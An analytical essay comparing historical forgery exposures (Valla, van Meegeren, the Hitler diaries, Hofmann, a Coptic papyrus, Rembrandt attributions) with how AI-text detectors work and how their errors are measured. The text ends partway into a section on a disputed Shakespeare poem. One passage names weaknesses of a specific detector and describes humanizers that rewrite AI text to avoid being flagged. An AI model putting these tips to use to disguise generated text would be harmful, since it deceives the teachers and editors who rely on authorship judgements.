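# What the history of forgery detection predicts for telling AI-written text from human text

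## How forgeries and AI-written text are detected, and how errors are counted

Forgery detection is the practice of telling genuine documents, artworks and writings from ones made to pass as genuine. Scholars, document examiners and courts have done it for centuries. AI-text detection, which is much newer, means judging, usually from the words alone, whether a person or a large language model wrote a text. A large language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that writes by repeatedly choosing a probable next word. Schools, publishers and newsrooms now use commercial software for this, and a student can lose a grade or a writer a job over a positive result.

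Forgery detection has a long record, with some brilliant exposures and some bad mistakes. Much of that record comes from contests with forgers who learned how the tests worked and changed their forgeries to pass them. Anyone who wants to pass off AI text as their own work is in a similar position. Using this record to judge whether people can rely on AI-text detection requires common terms for the two fields and a clear view of where they differ.

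### Authentication and attribution

Authentication means deciding whether an object or text is what somebody presents it as. Attribution means deciding which person, workshop or machine made it. An expert can be certain that a letter with a famous signature is a fake and still have no idea who wrote it. An AI detector makes only a coarse attribution, to a person or a machine, but whoever reads the result then uses it to authenticate the text. Even a correct result can mislead them. If a student hands in an essay that a classmate wrote, a perfect detector would pass it because a human wrote it, even though the essay is not what she presents it as.

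In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading AI models single texts and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one, and which human or which company's AI it was. The models could often answer all three questions.

Evidence for either kind of decision comes from the physical object, from content and style, and from provenance. If a dealer offers a letter as the work of an eighteenth-century statesman, an examiner can study the paper, the ink and the pressure of the pen. A historian can check whether the letter mentions anything that happened after its supposed date, and whether it reads like the statesman's other letters. Judging the style requires comparison samples, which are material of known origin. Provenance is the documented history of where the letter came from and who held or changed it.

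An editor who suspects a reporter of filing AI-written articles has fewer kinds of evidence to check. A guide to detection tools from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, suggests comparing the articles with the reporter's older work and asking for a document history, which is a form of provenance. Some AI companies also watermark their output with a hidden statistical pattern that lets them recognise it later. Without any of these, the editor has to judge from the text alone.

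### How the detectors work

One family of detectors measures how predictable each word is to a language model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word based on the words so far, and a word is predictable if the model gave it a high probability. In *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, an explainer from the detection company GPTZero, Tian gives the example "Hi there, I am an AI ...", which a model would very likely continue with "assistant" and very rarely with "potato".

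The usual summary of predictability over a whole passage is perplexity. Multiply together the probabilities of all *n* words, take the *n*-th root, and turn the result upside down:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

As an invented example, suppose a model gives each of the first six words in Tian's sentence a probability of one in four. If it gives "assistant" one in two, the seven-word sentence has a perplexity of about 3.6. If the last word is instead "potato", at one in a million, the perplexity rises to about 24. One odd word greatly changes the perplexity of a short sentence, which is one reason these tests need longer passages.

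AI text tends to have low perplexity because most systems choose only among the more probable words. They do this because sampling from the whole vocabulary would occasionally produce a bad one (Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko, 2024, *Detecting AI-Generated Text*). People don't restrict their choices this way, and an early detection tool, *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), is based on that difference. It ranks each word by its position in a model's list of predictions and colours it green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. When the words were ranked with the language model GPT-2, human text used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as generated text did.

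Human text can also be predictable. A model easily predicts a passage that appeared many times in its training data. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the Declaration of Independence as an example of a human document on which perplexity methods fail. Predictability also depends on the model used to measure it. The detector's owner often has no access to the model that wrote the passage and must score it with another one.

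Plain word probability has become less reliable for such reasons, but researchers are still developing methods based on it. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) score each word twice with the same model, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last token (a word or piece of a word) before it. The difference is how much the earlier context raised the word's probability. They then subtract the average rise that the model's own predictions imply at that point, and sum the results across the passage. AI text tends to score higher than human text.

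The other family consists of classifiers, programs that learn to sort items from labelled examples. Emi and Spero describe how their company, Pangram, trained one:

1. They gathered about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier so that AI text was unlikely to have slipped in.
2. For a portion of these, they had language models write a "mirror", an AI text that closely matches the human one in content.
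3. They trained a first classifier on the human texts and their mirrors.
4. They ran it over the rest of the human documents, picked out the ones it wrongly flagged, had models write mirrors of those, and trained again.

The last step matters because most examples are easy, and a classifier soon stops learning from them. It learns more from the examples it gets wrong. GPTZero launched in January 2023 with a perplexity test but, by Tian's account, also switched to a trained classifier that autumn.

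A classifier can work without access to the model that wrote a text, but it needs training examples that resemble the text. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, trained five classifiers on two collections of answers to questions. Each was nearly perfect on new texts from the collection it had learned from but did worse on the other.

Another method, outside both families, is to ask a general-purpose AI model who wrote the text. This worked poorly for years, but Desai and colleagues found that by late 2026 the best general-purpose models matched trained detectors. These models can also give reasons in words.

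### Counting errors on 200 texts

Detection methods usually produce a score, and somebody has to decide what score is high enough to flag. Suppose a detector scores 200 texts, 100 written by people and 100 by AI, from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more AI-like text. The counts below are invented. The right-hand columns give the result if the detector flags every text from that row upwards.

| Score | Human texts | AI texts | Human texts flagged | AI texts flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
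|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 55 | 1 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 4 | 25 | 5 | 80 | 16 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 15 | 16 | 20 | 96 | 4.8 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 80 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

The threshold is the score above which the detector flags a text, and moving it changes the error rates without changing the detector. At a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags 5 of the 100 human texts, a **false positive rate** of 5%, and 80 of the 100 AI texts, a **detection rate** of 80%. A teacher who cannot accept five false accusations might raise the threshold to 0.75, which leaves one false accusation but misses 45 AI texts instead of 20. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches 96 AI texts but wrongly flags 20 human texts.

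A detection rate means little without a false positive rate, because any detector can reach 100% detection by flagging everything. Researchers therefore tend to compare detection rates at a fixed false positive rate. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses 1% when comparing open-source detectors, because false positives harm writers.

**AUROC** (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. The 200 texts make 10,000 pairs of one AI text and one human text. If two texts in the same row count as half a win, the AI text wins in about 9,460 pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.95. Random guessing would give 0.5. The invented detector performs similarly to Tang and colleagues' real method, which averaged an AUROC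 of 0.95 and a detection rate of 80% at a 5% false positive rate over three sets of test texts. Plain word probability averaged an AUROC of 0.58.

AUROC can also fall far below 0.5, which means the detector ranks texts backwards. When Tang and colleagues scored text by its plain probability under a small model, Falcon-7B, the AUROC was 0.78 for text from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B but 0.03 for text from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Falcon-7B assigned lower probabilities to nearly all of the smaller model's text than to human text.

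AUROC averages a detector's performance over all thresholds, so it can hide a bad result at the threshold that matters. Lastde++, an older detector in the same comparison, had almost the same AUROC, about 0.68, on two of the test sets, but at a 5% false positive rate it caught 43% of AI texts on one and 12% on the other. AUROC is therefore the wrong measure for choosing a detector when false accusations must be rare.

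The **likelihood ratio** is how many times more probable a result is if the text is AI-written than if it is human-written. With the threshold at 0.50, the detector flags 80% of AI texts and 5% of human ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 16. The actual score is more informative, because a flag doesn't distinguish borderline scores from high ones. For example, 25 AI texts and 4 human ones scored between 0.50 and 0.75, a ratio of only about 6. The odds that a text is AI-written depend on both the likelihood ratio and the base rate, which is the share of AI texts among all those tested.

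These rates depend on the texts as well as the detector. Tang and colleagues set a threshold to give 5% false positives on one set of texts, and the same threshold gave almost 7% on another. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) lists false positive rates of 0.02% for English academic writing and 0.49% for poetry, a roughly 25-fold difference within one product. Measuring rates that low takes many texts. A detector that made no mistakes on 100 human texts could still have an underlying false positive rate of around 3%. Pangram's figure for academic writing comes from nearly 63,000 documents.

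### How the two problems differ

**Digital text has no paper or ink to examine.** A file can carry an editing history, which is evidence of provenance, but that history is not copied when someone pastes the words into a new document.

**AI text usually imitates no particular person.** A forged letter has to resemble one writer's letters, so an examiner can compare it with them. A student's AI-written essay has to look like human writing, and the standard detectors compare it with human and AI writing in general, not with the student's earlier essays, even where a school has them. AI can imitate a particular writer if asked. The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in mid-2026 and found that they missed at most 1% of AI passages written from a basic prompt, but 10% to 18% of those in which the AI copied a given author's style from samples.

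**Detector builders can produce as many fakes as they like.** An examiner of paintings can study only fakes that have already been exposed, and the paintings used for comparison may include undetected ones. Pangram can generate a matching AI text for any human text it chooses. But detector builders need to know which model to generate the fakes with. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) describes a test of Pangram, run shortly after GPT 5.4's release, on 100 scientific abstracts which that model wrote. Pangram labelled 66% of them fully human, but did much better two months later, after an update. *SnapJudge* (2026), which deals with mathematical writing, found a similar drop in detection on two newer models, and retraining on a small sample of their text clearly improved it.

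**Evaders can test their text against the detector.** A forger of paintings usually faces the laboratory once, after finishing the work, and a failure there can end the scheme. Someone with an AI-written essay can run it through a public detector, change some words and run it again, in private and at little cost. Programs called humanizers automatically rewrite AI text so that detectors no longer flag it. Alexios Mantzarlis, who runs a publication about digital deception, found that the detector Pangram was weak on rhyme, repetition and archaic language. He then had AI write 588 samples with those features, and 86% of them passed as human, according to the Reuters Institute. Detector builders can respond by training on humanized text, as Adam and colleagues do with GPTZero.

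**One text may have both human and machine authors.** Some paintings were the shared work of a master and his assistants, but with AI text, shared authorship is routine. A person may write a draft and have a model polish it, or take a model's ideas and write them up in her own words. Detector makers classify these mixed texts differently. GPTZero puts a human draft polished by AI under its "AI" heading, while Pangram 3.3 has separate labels for lightly and moderately AI-assisted text. Scores can also be ambiguous. Adam and colleagues point out that "50% AI" might mean high confidence that a machine wrote half the document, or a 50% chance that a machine wrote all of it.

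What counts as an error also depends on how "AI" is defined. Tang and colleagues graded one set of scores in two ways. The texts included AI-edited human drafts and humanized AI drafts. The AUROC was 0.89 when "AI" meant that a machine wrote the first draft, and 0.66 when it meant that the final wording was machine-like.

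## Five forgeries and what exposed them

A forger who knows how examiners work can prepare for their tests, just as someone can run an AI-written essay through a detector before handing it in. Han van Meegeren, who painted fake Vermeers, and Mark Hofmann, who forged American historical documents, both prepared carefully, and experts accepted their work for years. Konrad Kujau, who forged the Hitler diaries, took care over little except the handwriting, but he still fooled three handwriting examiners.

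### The Donation of Constantine

The Donation of Constantine is a forged document in which the Roman emperor Constantine gives Pope Sylvester I and his successors authority over Rome and the western empire. Someone wrote it long after Constantine died in 337, most historians think in the eighth century, and popes later cited it in disputes with emperors. Hardly anyone at the time tested documents by their language, so the forger had little reason to worry about such tests. But readers did know a popular legend in which Sylvester cures Constantine of leprosy and baptises him, and the forger built the document around it.

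Church lawyers accepted the document and put it in their collections. The emperor Otto III did call it a fake in 1001, and in 1433 the churchman Nicholas of Cusa pointed out that he could find no trace of it in the early histories. But opponents more often disputed its legal force than its authenticity. Dante, for example, didn't dispute that Constantine had tried to give the empire away, but held that he had no right to do so.

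The Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla made the decisive case against the Donation of Constantine in 1440, largely from its wording. The document lists "satraps" among Constantine's officials, a title for Persian governors that Romans did not use for their own. It names Constantinople as one of the great seats of the church, but Constantine had not yet founded the city at the document's supposed date. It describes a diadem as a gold crown, when a diadem in Constantine's day was a band of cloth. Valla also raised practical questions, such as why no historian of the period had recorded the emperor giving away half his empire.

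Valla was hardly impartial, since he worked for King Alfonso of Aragon, who was fighting the pope over Naples. His bias mattered little, because anyone who read Latin could check his examples. The document was about seven hundred years old when Valla exposed it, and another century and a half passed before Cesare Baronius, the leading Catholic historian of his time, conceded that it was forged.

### Van Meegeren's Vermeers

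Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter of modest reputation, set out in the 1930s to fool the experts on Johannes Vermeer. He was an adaptive forger, one who learns what the tests detect and changes the product to pass them. A common test was to rub a painting with alcohol, which softens oil paint that is only a few years old. Van Meegeren mixed his paint with a synthetic resin, the basis of Bakelite plastic, and baked the picture until alcohol no longer affected it. He worked on seventeenth-century canvas, scraping off most of the old picture but keeping the cracked bottom layer so that its cracks would come through the new paint. He then darkened the cracks with ink to imitate old dirt.

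He chose his subject just as carefully. Few religious paintings by Vermeer survive, and some scholars suspected that he had painted more, under Italian influence. *The Supper at Emmaus*, which van Meegeren finished in 1937, looked like one of the missing works. The eminent critic Abraham Bredius declared it a masterpiece, and a Rotterdam museum bought it. An agent of the art dealer Joseph Duveen saw the picture that year and cabled New York that it was a "rotten fake", but this opinion was private and the sale went ahead.

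Van Meegeren was exposed by his own confession, not by a test. During the war one of his fake Vermeers went to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, and in 1945 the Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling a national treasure to the enemy. He confessed to the lesser crime of forgery. Not everyone believed him, so he painted another "Vermeer", *The Young Christ*, in front of his guards, as Nickell (1996) recounts in *Detecting Forgery*. Chemists who now knew what to look for found the resin and the ink. In the Göring picture they also found cobalt blue, a nineteenth-century pigment. A court convicted him in 1947. *Emmaus* had passed as genuine for eight years, and without the sale to Göring it might have done so for much longer.

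### The Hitler diaries

In April 1982 two journalists from the West German magazine *Stern* visited Josef Henke, the archivist responsible for Nazi Party records at the German Federal Archives. They showed him several loose sheets that seemed to be in Adolf Hitler's handwriting, but didn't mention that the magazine was buying a whole set of Hitler diaries. In *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries*, Henke recalls that nothing on the sheets showed which office or agency they came from, so historians had little to check. He advised the journalists to bring in handwriting and scientific experts.

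Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia in Stuttgart, had practised the old German script that Hitler used. Harris notes in *Selling Hitler* that Kujau could write in Hitler's hand almost as fast as in his own, so his forgeries lacked the tremor that slow copying produces. His other preparations were crude. He wrote in cheap modern notebooks and sprinkled tea on the pages to make them look old.

The archive sent four of *Stern*'s documents, three originals and a copy, to the Rhineland-Palatinate criminal police. In May 1982 the police examiner found that the writing matched Hitler's. *Stern* had meanwhile hired two outside experts, who reached the same conclusion. They were Max Frei-Sulzer, a former head of forensics for the Zurich police, and Ordway Hilton, a retired examiner from the New York police.

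Accounts differ on which comparison samples the examiners had. Henke and Harris both say the police used genuine Hitler autographs from the archive, and Harris adds that the police examiner still called three of the documents genuine "with a probability bordering on certainty". According to Harris, the two outside experts received a mixture of genuine and forged samples. One of them, Hilton, had seven supposedly authentic samples, but four were Kujau forgeries from the private collection of Gerd Heidemann, the *Stern* reporter who was buying the diaries. Hilton noticed that the cross-stroke in the "A" of "Adolf" slanted downward in the archive's photocopies and was level in Heidemann's originals, but he gave the difference little weight because signatures often change over the years.

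DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries* (2023) implies that the police also had some of Kujau's samples. Henke is the better witness, because his own archive supplied the police, and Harris supports him. The disagreement affects how much to blame the method. Kujau's samples partly excuse Hilton and Frei-Sulzer, but the police examiner had genuine samples and still got it wrong.

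Other specialists did better with the same handwriting. The New York autograph dealer Charles Hamilton found the writing in photocopies of a few excerpts too smooth and consistent to be Hitler's, according to Time's *Hitler's Forged Diaries*. *Hitler's Handwriting* (Hensher, 2012) reports that Kenneth Rendell, another dealer, compared letterforms systematically and found that the capital E, H and K in the 1932 volume were strikingly unlike Hitler's. Only controlled tests can show how often examiners make such mistakes.

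The examiners had also seen very little of the diaries. *New twist swells uproar over alleged Hitler diaries*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports the archive's president, Hans Booms, as saying that his office had passed eight Hitler documents for *Stern*, only one of which seemed to come from the diaries. *Stern* treated the results as proof that the whole set was genuine. When the British historian Hugh Trevor-Roper inspected the volumes in a Zurich bank, *Stern*'s staff wrongly told him that chemists had dated the paper to the right period. Harris writes that the size of the collection also impressed Trevor-Roper, who couldn't see why anyone would forge sixty volumes when six would do. A forger with a language model could produce sixty volumes with hardly more effort than six.

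Laboratory tests could have exposed the forgery early. From July 1982, the Federal Criminal Police Office had nine documents to test, but it was busy. In March 1983 its expert told Henke that at least one sheet might contain a paper whitener unknown in Hitler's lifetime, and that he wanted a paper chemist's opinion. *Stern* announced the diaries on 22 April anyway. Harris thinks a practising forensic expert would have found the postwar chemicals within five hours.

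Henke then obtained three complete volumes, which he and a colleague, Klaus Oldenhage, examined independently. They found an entry about a law that the government had never issued. In another, dated 9 January 1934, Hitler tries to stop President Hindenburg from sparing the man convicted of burning down the Reichstag, although Hindenburg had refused mercy three days earlier. A third entry gives a minister a title that came into official use only four months later.

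Some officials at the interior ministry still wanted more, so *Stern* sent another four volumes. From these, Henke found that Kujau had copied, often word for word, from the Nazi Party newspaper and from Max Domarus's published chronology of Hitler's speeches, and had repeated their mistakes. For instance, Domarus put the crowd at a rally in Breslau at half a million, while more reliable reports put it at 130,000, and *Time* lists this among the errors copied into the diaries.

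Kujau also made mistakes of his own. In 1937 Hitler sent General von Epp a telegram congratulating him on the fiftieth anniversary of his joining the army. In the diary, von Epp congratulates Hitler on the anniversary, though Hitler was only 48. Time attributes this mistake to Domarus, but Henke writes that Domarus had the telegram right and Kujau swapped the sender and recipient.

Laboratory tests also indicated that the diaries were forged. The paper glowed under ultraviolet light, a sign of whiteners from the mid-1950s or later. The bindings contained postwar glue and synthetic fibres, and the ink in two of three volumes was no more than two years old, according to Shell's *The Pursuit of Fakery* (1983). Booms announced the forgery on 6 May 1983, two weeks after *Stern* announced the diaries and thirteen months after Henke first saw the loose sheets. He dated the diaries to about 1964,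 nearly twenty years too early. Henke thought that any historian who knew the period could have exposed them.

### Mark Hofmann's documents

Mark Hofmann, a dealer in Salt Lake City, sold forged documents about the early Mormon Church and other forged Americana, such as a Betsy Ross letter. The most famous was the "salamander letter," dated 1830 and attributed to Martin Harris, an early follower of the church's founder, Joseph Smith. It describes a magical white salamander in place of the angel in the official story.

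Hofmann had learned early that experts could be wrong. At 15 he altered the mint mark on a coin, and the US Treasury pronounced it genuine. In the lecture *The Truth is the Most Important Thing*, Roberts (1988) quotes his reasoning that a coin the Treasury calls genuine "is genuine by definition". For his documents he used old paper and mixed a nineteenth-century type of ink, which he aged chemically. Police searching his house found a copy of *Great Forgers and Famous Fakes*, which contains a recipe for such ink. The book is by Charles Hamilton, the dealer who recognized the Hitler diaries as fakes from photocopies. Hamilton also authenticated one of Hofmann's forged Joseph Smith letters.

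Hofmann prepared the contents as carefully as the materials. He told prosecutors that he asked himself "what could have been?" and wrote what historians might plausibly discover. The salamander letter resembled an 1834 anti-Mormon book so closely that one critic, Jerald Tanner, suggested the book as its source. Hofmann later confirmed this, according to *The Truth Is the Most Important Thing*, an article that shares the lecture's title.

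Mark Hofmann's forgeries fooled manuscript experts at the Library of Congress, the American Antiquarian Society and the FBI, according to Sillitoe's *Hofmann, Mark*. Technical examiners confirmed that his salamander letter had the right kind of paper and ink, but they had not dated the ink or the writing. A forger with old paper and a good ink recipe would have got the same result. Hofmann also passed a polygraph test.

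Hofmann also supplied evidence to support his own forgeries. Experts compared the handwriting of the salamander letter with a sample of Martin Harris's writing from the church archives. According to Jones in *The White Salamander Murders*, Hofmann had forged that sample too and traded it to the church years before. Builders of AI detectors face a similar risk if AI text slips into the writing they treat as human, which is why Pangram trained on human documents from 2021 or earlier.

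Hofmann, like van Meegeren, was exposed through the investigation of another crime. In October 1985 he killed two people with pipe bombs to avoid discovery after taking money for a collection of papers that didn't exist. A third bomb injured him. Investigators needed a motive, and George Throckmorton, a document examiner for the state of Utah, suggested forgery. He brought in William Flynn, an examiner from Arizona, partly because Flynn was not a Mormon and people might doubt a Mormon's findings.

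Throckmorton saw under the microscope that the ink on a Hofmann document had cracked in a pattern like alligator skin. He asked Flynn to hand him sheets from a Hofmann pile and an ordinary pile without saying which pile each came from. He got the first two right, then identified two sheets from the ordinary pile as Hofmanns. The next day the archivist reported that several of the "ordinary" sheets had also come from Hofmann, which explained the two apparent false positives. When they corrected the piles and repeated the test, Throckmorton was right every time.

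A promissory note from the church's early days gave them even better evidence, because it had genuine and forged ink on the same sheet. Hofmann had added Joseph Smith's signature to the back of a genuine note to raise its value. The ink of the signature had cracked, but the ink on the front was smooth.

Flynn still needed to explain the cracks. He made iron-based ink and aged it with sodium hydroxide, which turned it a convincing rusty colour within minutes, but it stayed smooth. Then he found Hamilton's recipe, which included gum arabic, a thickener. With the gum added, the aged ink cracked. Hofmann had given himself away by copying the historical recipe closely. His first known forgery dates from 1979, about six years before he was exposed.

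Hofmann made at least one obvious mistake in that time that didn't expose him. He sold a land deed apparently signed in 1822 by Solomon Spaulding, who had died in 1816. The dealer who bought it noticed the date, but took it as a reason to pay less and bought the deed for the other signature on it.

### The Gospel of Jesus's Wife

In September 2012, Karen King, a historian of early Christianity at Harvard, presented a scrap of papyrus about the size of a bank card. It was written in Coptic, an Egyptian language, and included the words "Jesus said to them, 'My wife'". The owner had asked King not to name him.

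Nobody has established who made the fragment or how much that person knew about laboratory testing, but the materials were well chosen. The papyrus was old, and the ink was made of soot, like much ancient ink, and its composition alone doesn't reveal its age. A first radiocarbon test dated the papyrus to several centuries before Jesus's birth. A second dated it to around the eighth century CE, and King relied on that one. Nothing in the results she published in April 2014 pointed to a modern forgery.

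Scholars had already found problems in the wording. Within days of the announcement, Francis Watson of Durham University showed that nearly all the fragment's phrases also occur in the Gospel of Thomas, an ancient collection of Jesus's sayings, as if someone had taken them from it and rearranged them. Andrew Bernhard then found that a grammatical error in the fragment matched a typing error in a version of Thomas that had been online since 2002.

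In the same month as King's publication, Christian Askeland examined a second papyrus from the same owner, a piece of the Gospel of John in what looked like the same hand. Its line breaks matched every second line break in a 1924 edition. Its dialect had died out centuries before the papyrus's radiocarbon date. Most specialists regarded the matter as settled.

King did not concede until June 2016. That month, in *The Atlantic*, the journalist Ariel Sabar identified the papyrus's owner as Walter Fritz, a Florida businessman who had once studied Egyptology in Berlin. Sabar also showed that Fritz's account of where the papyrus came from didn't hold up. Fritz denied forging it. The first good evidence of forgery had emerged within days, but the evidence from its provenance, which King had not investigated, took nearly four years.

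### How forgers and critics taught each other

The historian Anthony Grafton argues in *Forgers and Critics* (1990) that forgers and critics have improved each other's methods since antiquity. Some people were both forgers and critics. Annius of Viterbo, who published a set of forged ancient histories in 1498, also promoted rules for telling false sources from genuine ones. Erasmus exposed the supposed letters between Seneca and St Paul and, according to Grafton, forged a work that he attributed to St Cyprian.

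Hofmann fits this pattern well. He owned a book on famous forgers that included an ink recipe, and examiners developed a new detection method in the hunt for him, as Pugh (1992) notes in *Inventory of the Salamander collection*. Kujau doesn't fit it, because he learned almost nothing from the critics and the tests that exposed him were already routine.

Forgers can also respond by removing the evidence that a test needs. Shell describes how a forger can attach a real signature to a false promissory note, photocopy the result and "lose" the original, which leaves the examiner no ink or pen pressure to study. Paul Osborn, a document analyst whom Shell interviewed in 1983, called copying machines the most dangerous pitfall in the business. Anyone judging pasted digital text also has no physical evidence to examine.

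Grafton also claims that forgers leave traces of their own period, however skilled they are. For example, the Hitler diaries were written on postwar paper, and the Coptic fragment contained a typing error from the internet. Hofmann is a partial exception. The process he used to age the ink cracked it, but neither his language nor his choice of materials gave the forgery away.

An anachronism is strong evidence of forgery because genuine items hardly ever contain one. A real diary from 1934 has almost no chance of containing a whitener from the 1950s, so finding one gives a very large likelihood ratio in favour of forgery. Passing a test is much weaker evidence that a document is genuine. If, hypothetically, 99% of genuine documents and 90% of a careful forger's documents pass an ink test, then a pass has a likelihood ratio for forgery of about 0.9, where 1 would mean no information. An anachronism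 can also mislead, since a monk copying a genuine charter two centuries later might have modernised its wording.

AI-written text rarely contains evidence of this kind. A student's AI-written essay dates from the same week as her classmates' essays, so it need not contain anything out of place. Sometimes a writer leaves in a line that the chatbot addressed to the user, which is about as damning as a whitener. Otherwise a detector must rely on tendencies, such as predictable wording, that also appear to some degree in human writing.

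Grafton also found that critics were most rigorous with texts they had reason to dislike. He follows three scholars from different eras who each analysed the Hermetic writings, a body of supposedly ancient Egyptian wisdom, with great skill but were much less critical of texts that agreed with their own beliefs. Bredius, who welcomed *Emmaus*, and *Stern*'s managers, who hoped for the scoop of the century, had similar reasons not to look too closely.

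### Whether detection works mainly in hindsight

The art historian Max J. Friedländer remarked that forgeries must be served hot. He explained in *On Art and Connoisseurship* (1942) that each generation sees an old master differently, so a fake Donatello that satisfied the experts of 1870 would no longer satisfy those of 1930. Many people now see the faces of 1930s film stars in Van Meegeren's pictures and wonder how anyone took them for Vermeers.

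The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a reason for this in *Languages of Art* (1968). While experts accepted van Meegeren's pictures as Vermeers, those pictures helped define what a Vermeer looked like, and each new fake resembled them. Once experts removed the fakes from that group, it became easy to see how they differed from the real Vermeers. On this account, the experts had gained better comparison samples rather than better eyesight.

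Detection doesn't always work this way, and in these five cases experts sometimes caught forgeries of their own time quickly. Watson needed days, and Henke needed about a week once he had whole volumes to read. Duveen's agent rejected *Emmaus* in the year van Meegeren finished it. Exposure was often delayed by secrecy, or because the people in charge didn't want to ask. Valla's argument about satraps would have worked just as well in 900, if someone had made it.

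Hindsight makes early doubters look wiser than they may have been, because nobody keeps a list of the people who doubted genuine works. It also makes the fraud look obvious. Before 1985, only Hofmann knew about all ten of the spectacular finds that Roberts lists, which include the earliest and last Joseph Smith letters. Roberts comments that it is easy now to say "No one could have really found all those documents."

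The delay that Friedländer described also occurs with AI detectors, but it is shorter. Pangram, for example, did poorly on GPT 5.4's abstracts at first but had improved within two months. Teachers usually have to grade an essay that term, whereas museums can test a painting again when methods improve.

### The forgeries nobody has caught

Historians know about these five forgeries because they were eventually exposed. We can't calculate a detection rate from them because they don't show how many fakes remain undetected in museums and archives. Suppose scholars have exposed 100 forgeries of some kind. The detection rate is 91% if 10 more remain undetected, but only 10% if 900 do.

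Even after a forger confesses, some forgeries may remain unidentified. By May 1988, according to Roberts, examiners had identified more than 100 different Hofmann forgeries, but several hundred other items he had handled were still in question.

How these cases came to light also suggests that similar forgeries remain undetected. Van Meegeren and Hofmann prepared their forgeries for laboratory tests more thoroughly than Kujau did, and neither was caught until investigators pursued him for a different crime. An equally skilled forger who was never investigated for something else might never be discovered.

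Grafton estimates that perhaps half of the legal documents from the Merovingian period of Frankish rule, which ended in 751, are fakes, as are perhaps two-thirds of the documents issued to clergy before 1100. Many of these fakes were used for centuries before scholars found reasons to reject them. The estimates cover only forgeries that have been detected, so they don't measure how many remain undetected today.

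A collection of exposed forgeries also can't be used to estimate the false positive rate, meaning how often experts condemn genuine items. It contains no genuine items, so an expert who condemned everything would be right in all five cases.

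## Attributions that were reversed or never settled

Experts sometimes condemn genuine works, and several well-documented cases involve Rembrandt's paintings. Doubts about his work arise mostly because of his pupils, not forgers. From 1628 to 1663 he trained young painters who tried to work as much like him as they could, and scholars have disagreed for over a century about which pictures are his.

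### Rembrandt's catalogue

Wilhelm Valentiner listed 714 Rembrandts in a catalogue of 1909 and its 1921 supplement. Abraham Bredius counted 611 in 1935, two years before he acclaimed van Meegeren's *Emmaus* as a Vermeer. Horst Gerson accepted 420 in 1968, and Christian Tümpel accepted 285 in 1986. Van de Wetering (2008) gives these totals in *Connoisseurship and Rembrandt's Paintings*.

The Dutch government funded the Rembrandt Research Project, which began in 1968 and was meant to settle which paintings were by Rembrandt. Its members travelled in pairs to examine every candidate painting and classed each as accepted, undecided or rejected. They expected laboratory work to expose many later imitations, but tree-ring dating, thread counts, paint samples and X-rays turned up hardly any. Most of the doubtful pictures could have come from Rembrandt's own workshop, where master and pupils used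 the same materials.

So the Rembrandt Research Project fell back on style. Van de Wetering, a member, writes that the team started out believing earlier catalogues had attributed too many paintings to Rembrandt, and that its wish to give detailed reasons led it to impose a tidy development on a painter who kept experimenting. The team rejected or downgraded 116 paintings in its first three volumes, published from 1982 to 1989, according to *Corpus Rubenianum versus Rembrandt Research Project*.

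The Rembrandt Research Project's team broke up in 1993. It had rejected the attribution to Rembrandt of the Louvre's *Supper at Emmaus* of 1648 (a different picture from van Meegeren's), and Van de Wetering publicly disagreed. The Art Newspaper (2021) reports that everyone now accepts the painting as a Rembrandt. Van de Wetering took over the project and allowed for more variation in quality, for the pictures' different purposes, and for assistants' work on some of them. The last volume, in 2014, listed 348 Rembrandts, compared with the total of about 260 that the early volumes had been on course to reach.

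The higher total may also be wrong. Schwartz (2016) notes in *On Rembrandtness* that other scholars have challenged many of the additions and most of the rejections. The two totals differ largely because the criteria changed.

Some attributions are supported by evidence other than style. In 2006 Walter Liedtke of the Metropolitan Museum attributed *Girl in a Picture Frame*, a painting in Warsaw dated 1641, to Rembrandt's pupil Samuel van Hoogstraten. Van de Wetering replied that the panel is poplar, which was very unusual in Dutch workshops but which Rembrandt used for several paintings around 1640. Van Hoogstraten was about 14 in 1641 and joined Rembrandt's workshop in 1642 at the earliest.

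A self-portrait dated 1635 shows how much a wrong rejection can cost. In 1989 the project called it clumsy and gave it to the workshop. When its owner, Lady Samuel, died, each of her two daughters could keep one painting, but neither took this one after Sotheby's told them it would fetch about £20,000. It went to the National Trust, which stored it at Buckland Abbey in Devon. Van de Wetering had reopened the question in 2005, and once the Trust noticed his remarks, it had the picture examined and cleaned. He then said he was satisfied that it was a Rembrandt, and by 2014 its estimated value was £30 million. Schwartz complains that the project never explained why its 1989 criticisms no longer applied.

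### "A Funeral Elegy"

In 1612 a funeral poem for William Peter was published under the initials "W. S." Donald Foster, an English professor at Vassar College, published a book of stylistic tests on it in 1989 and concluded only that Shakespeare might well have written it. By 1996 he had run more tests and was saying without reservation that Shakespeare was the author. The New York Times reported the claim on its front page, and several North American editions of Shakespeare's works added the poem.

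Little besides style supported the claim that Shakespeare wrote the poem. Nobody knew of any connection between him and Peter, and many readers found the verse too dull to be Shakespeare's. Foster's collaborator Richard Abrams answered that the measurements were firm enough that ideas of what sounds "Shakespearean" would have to change.

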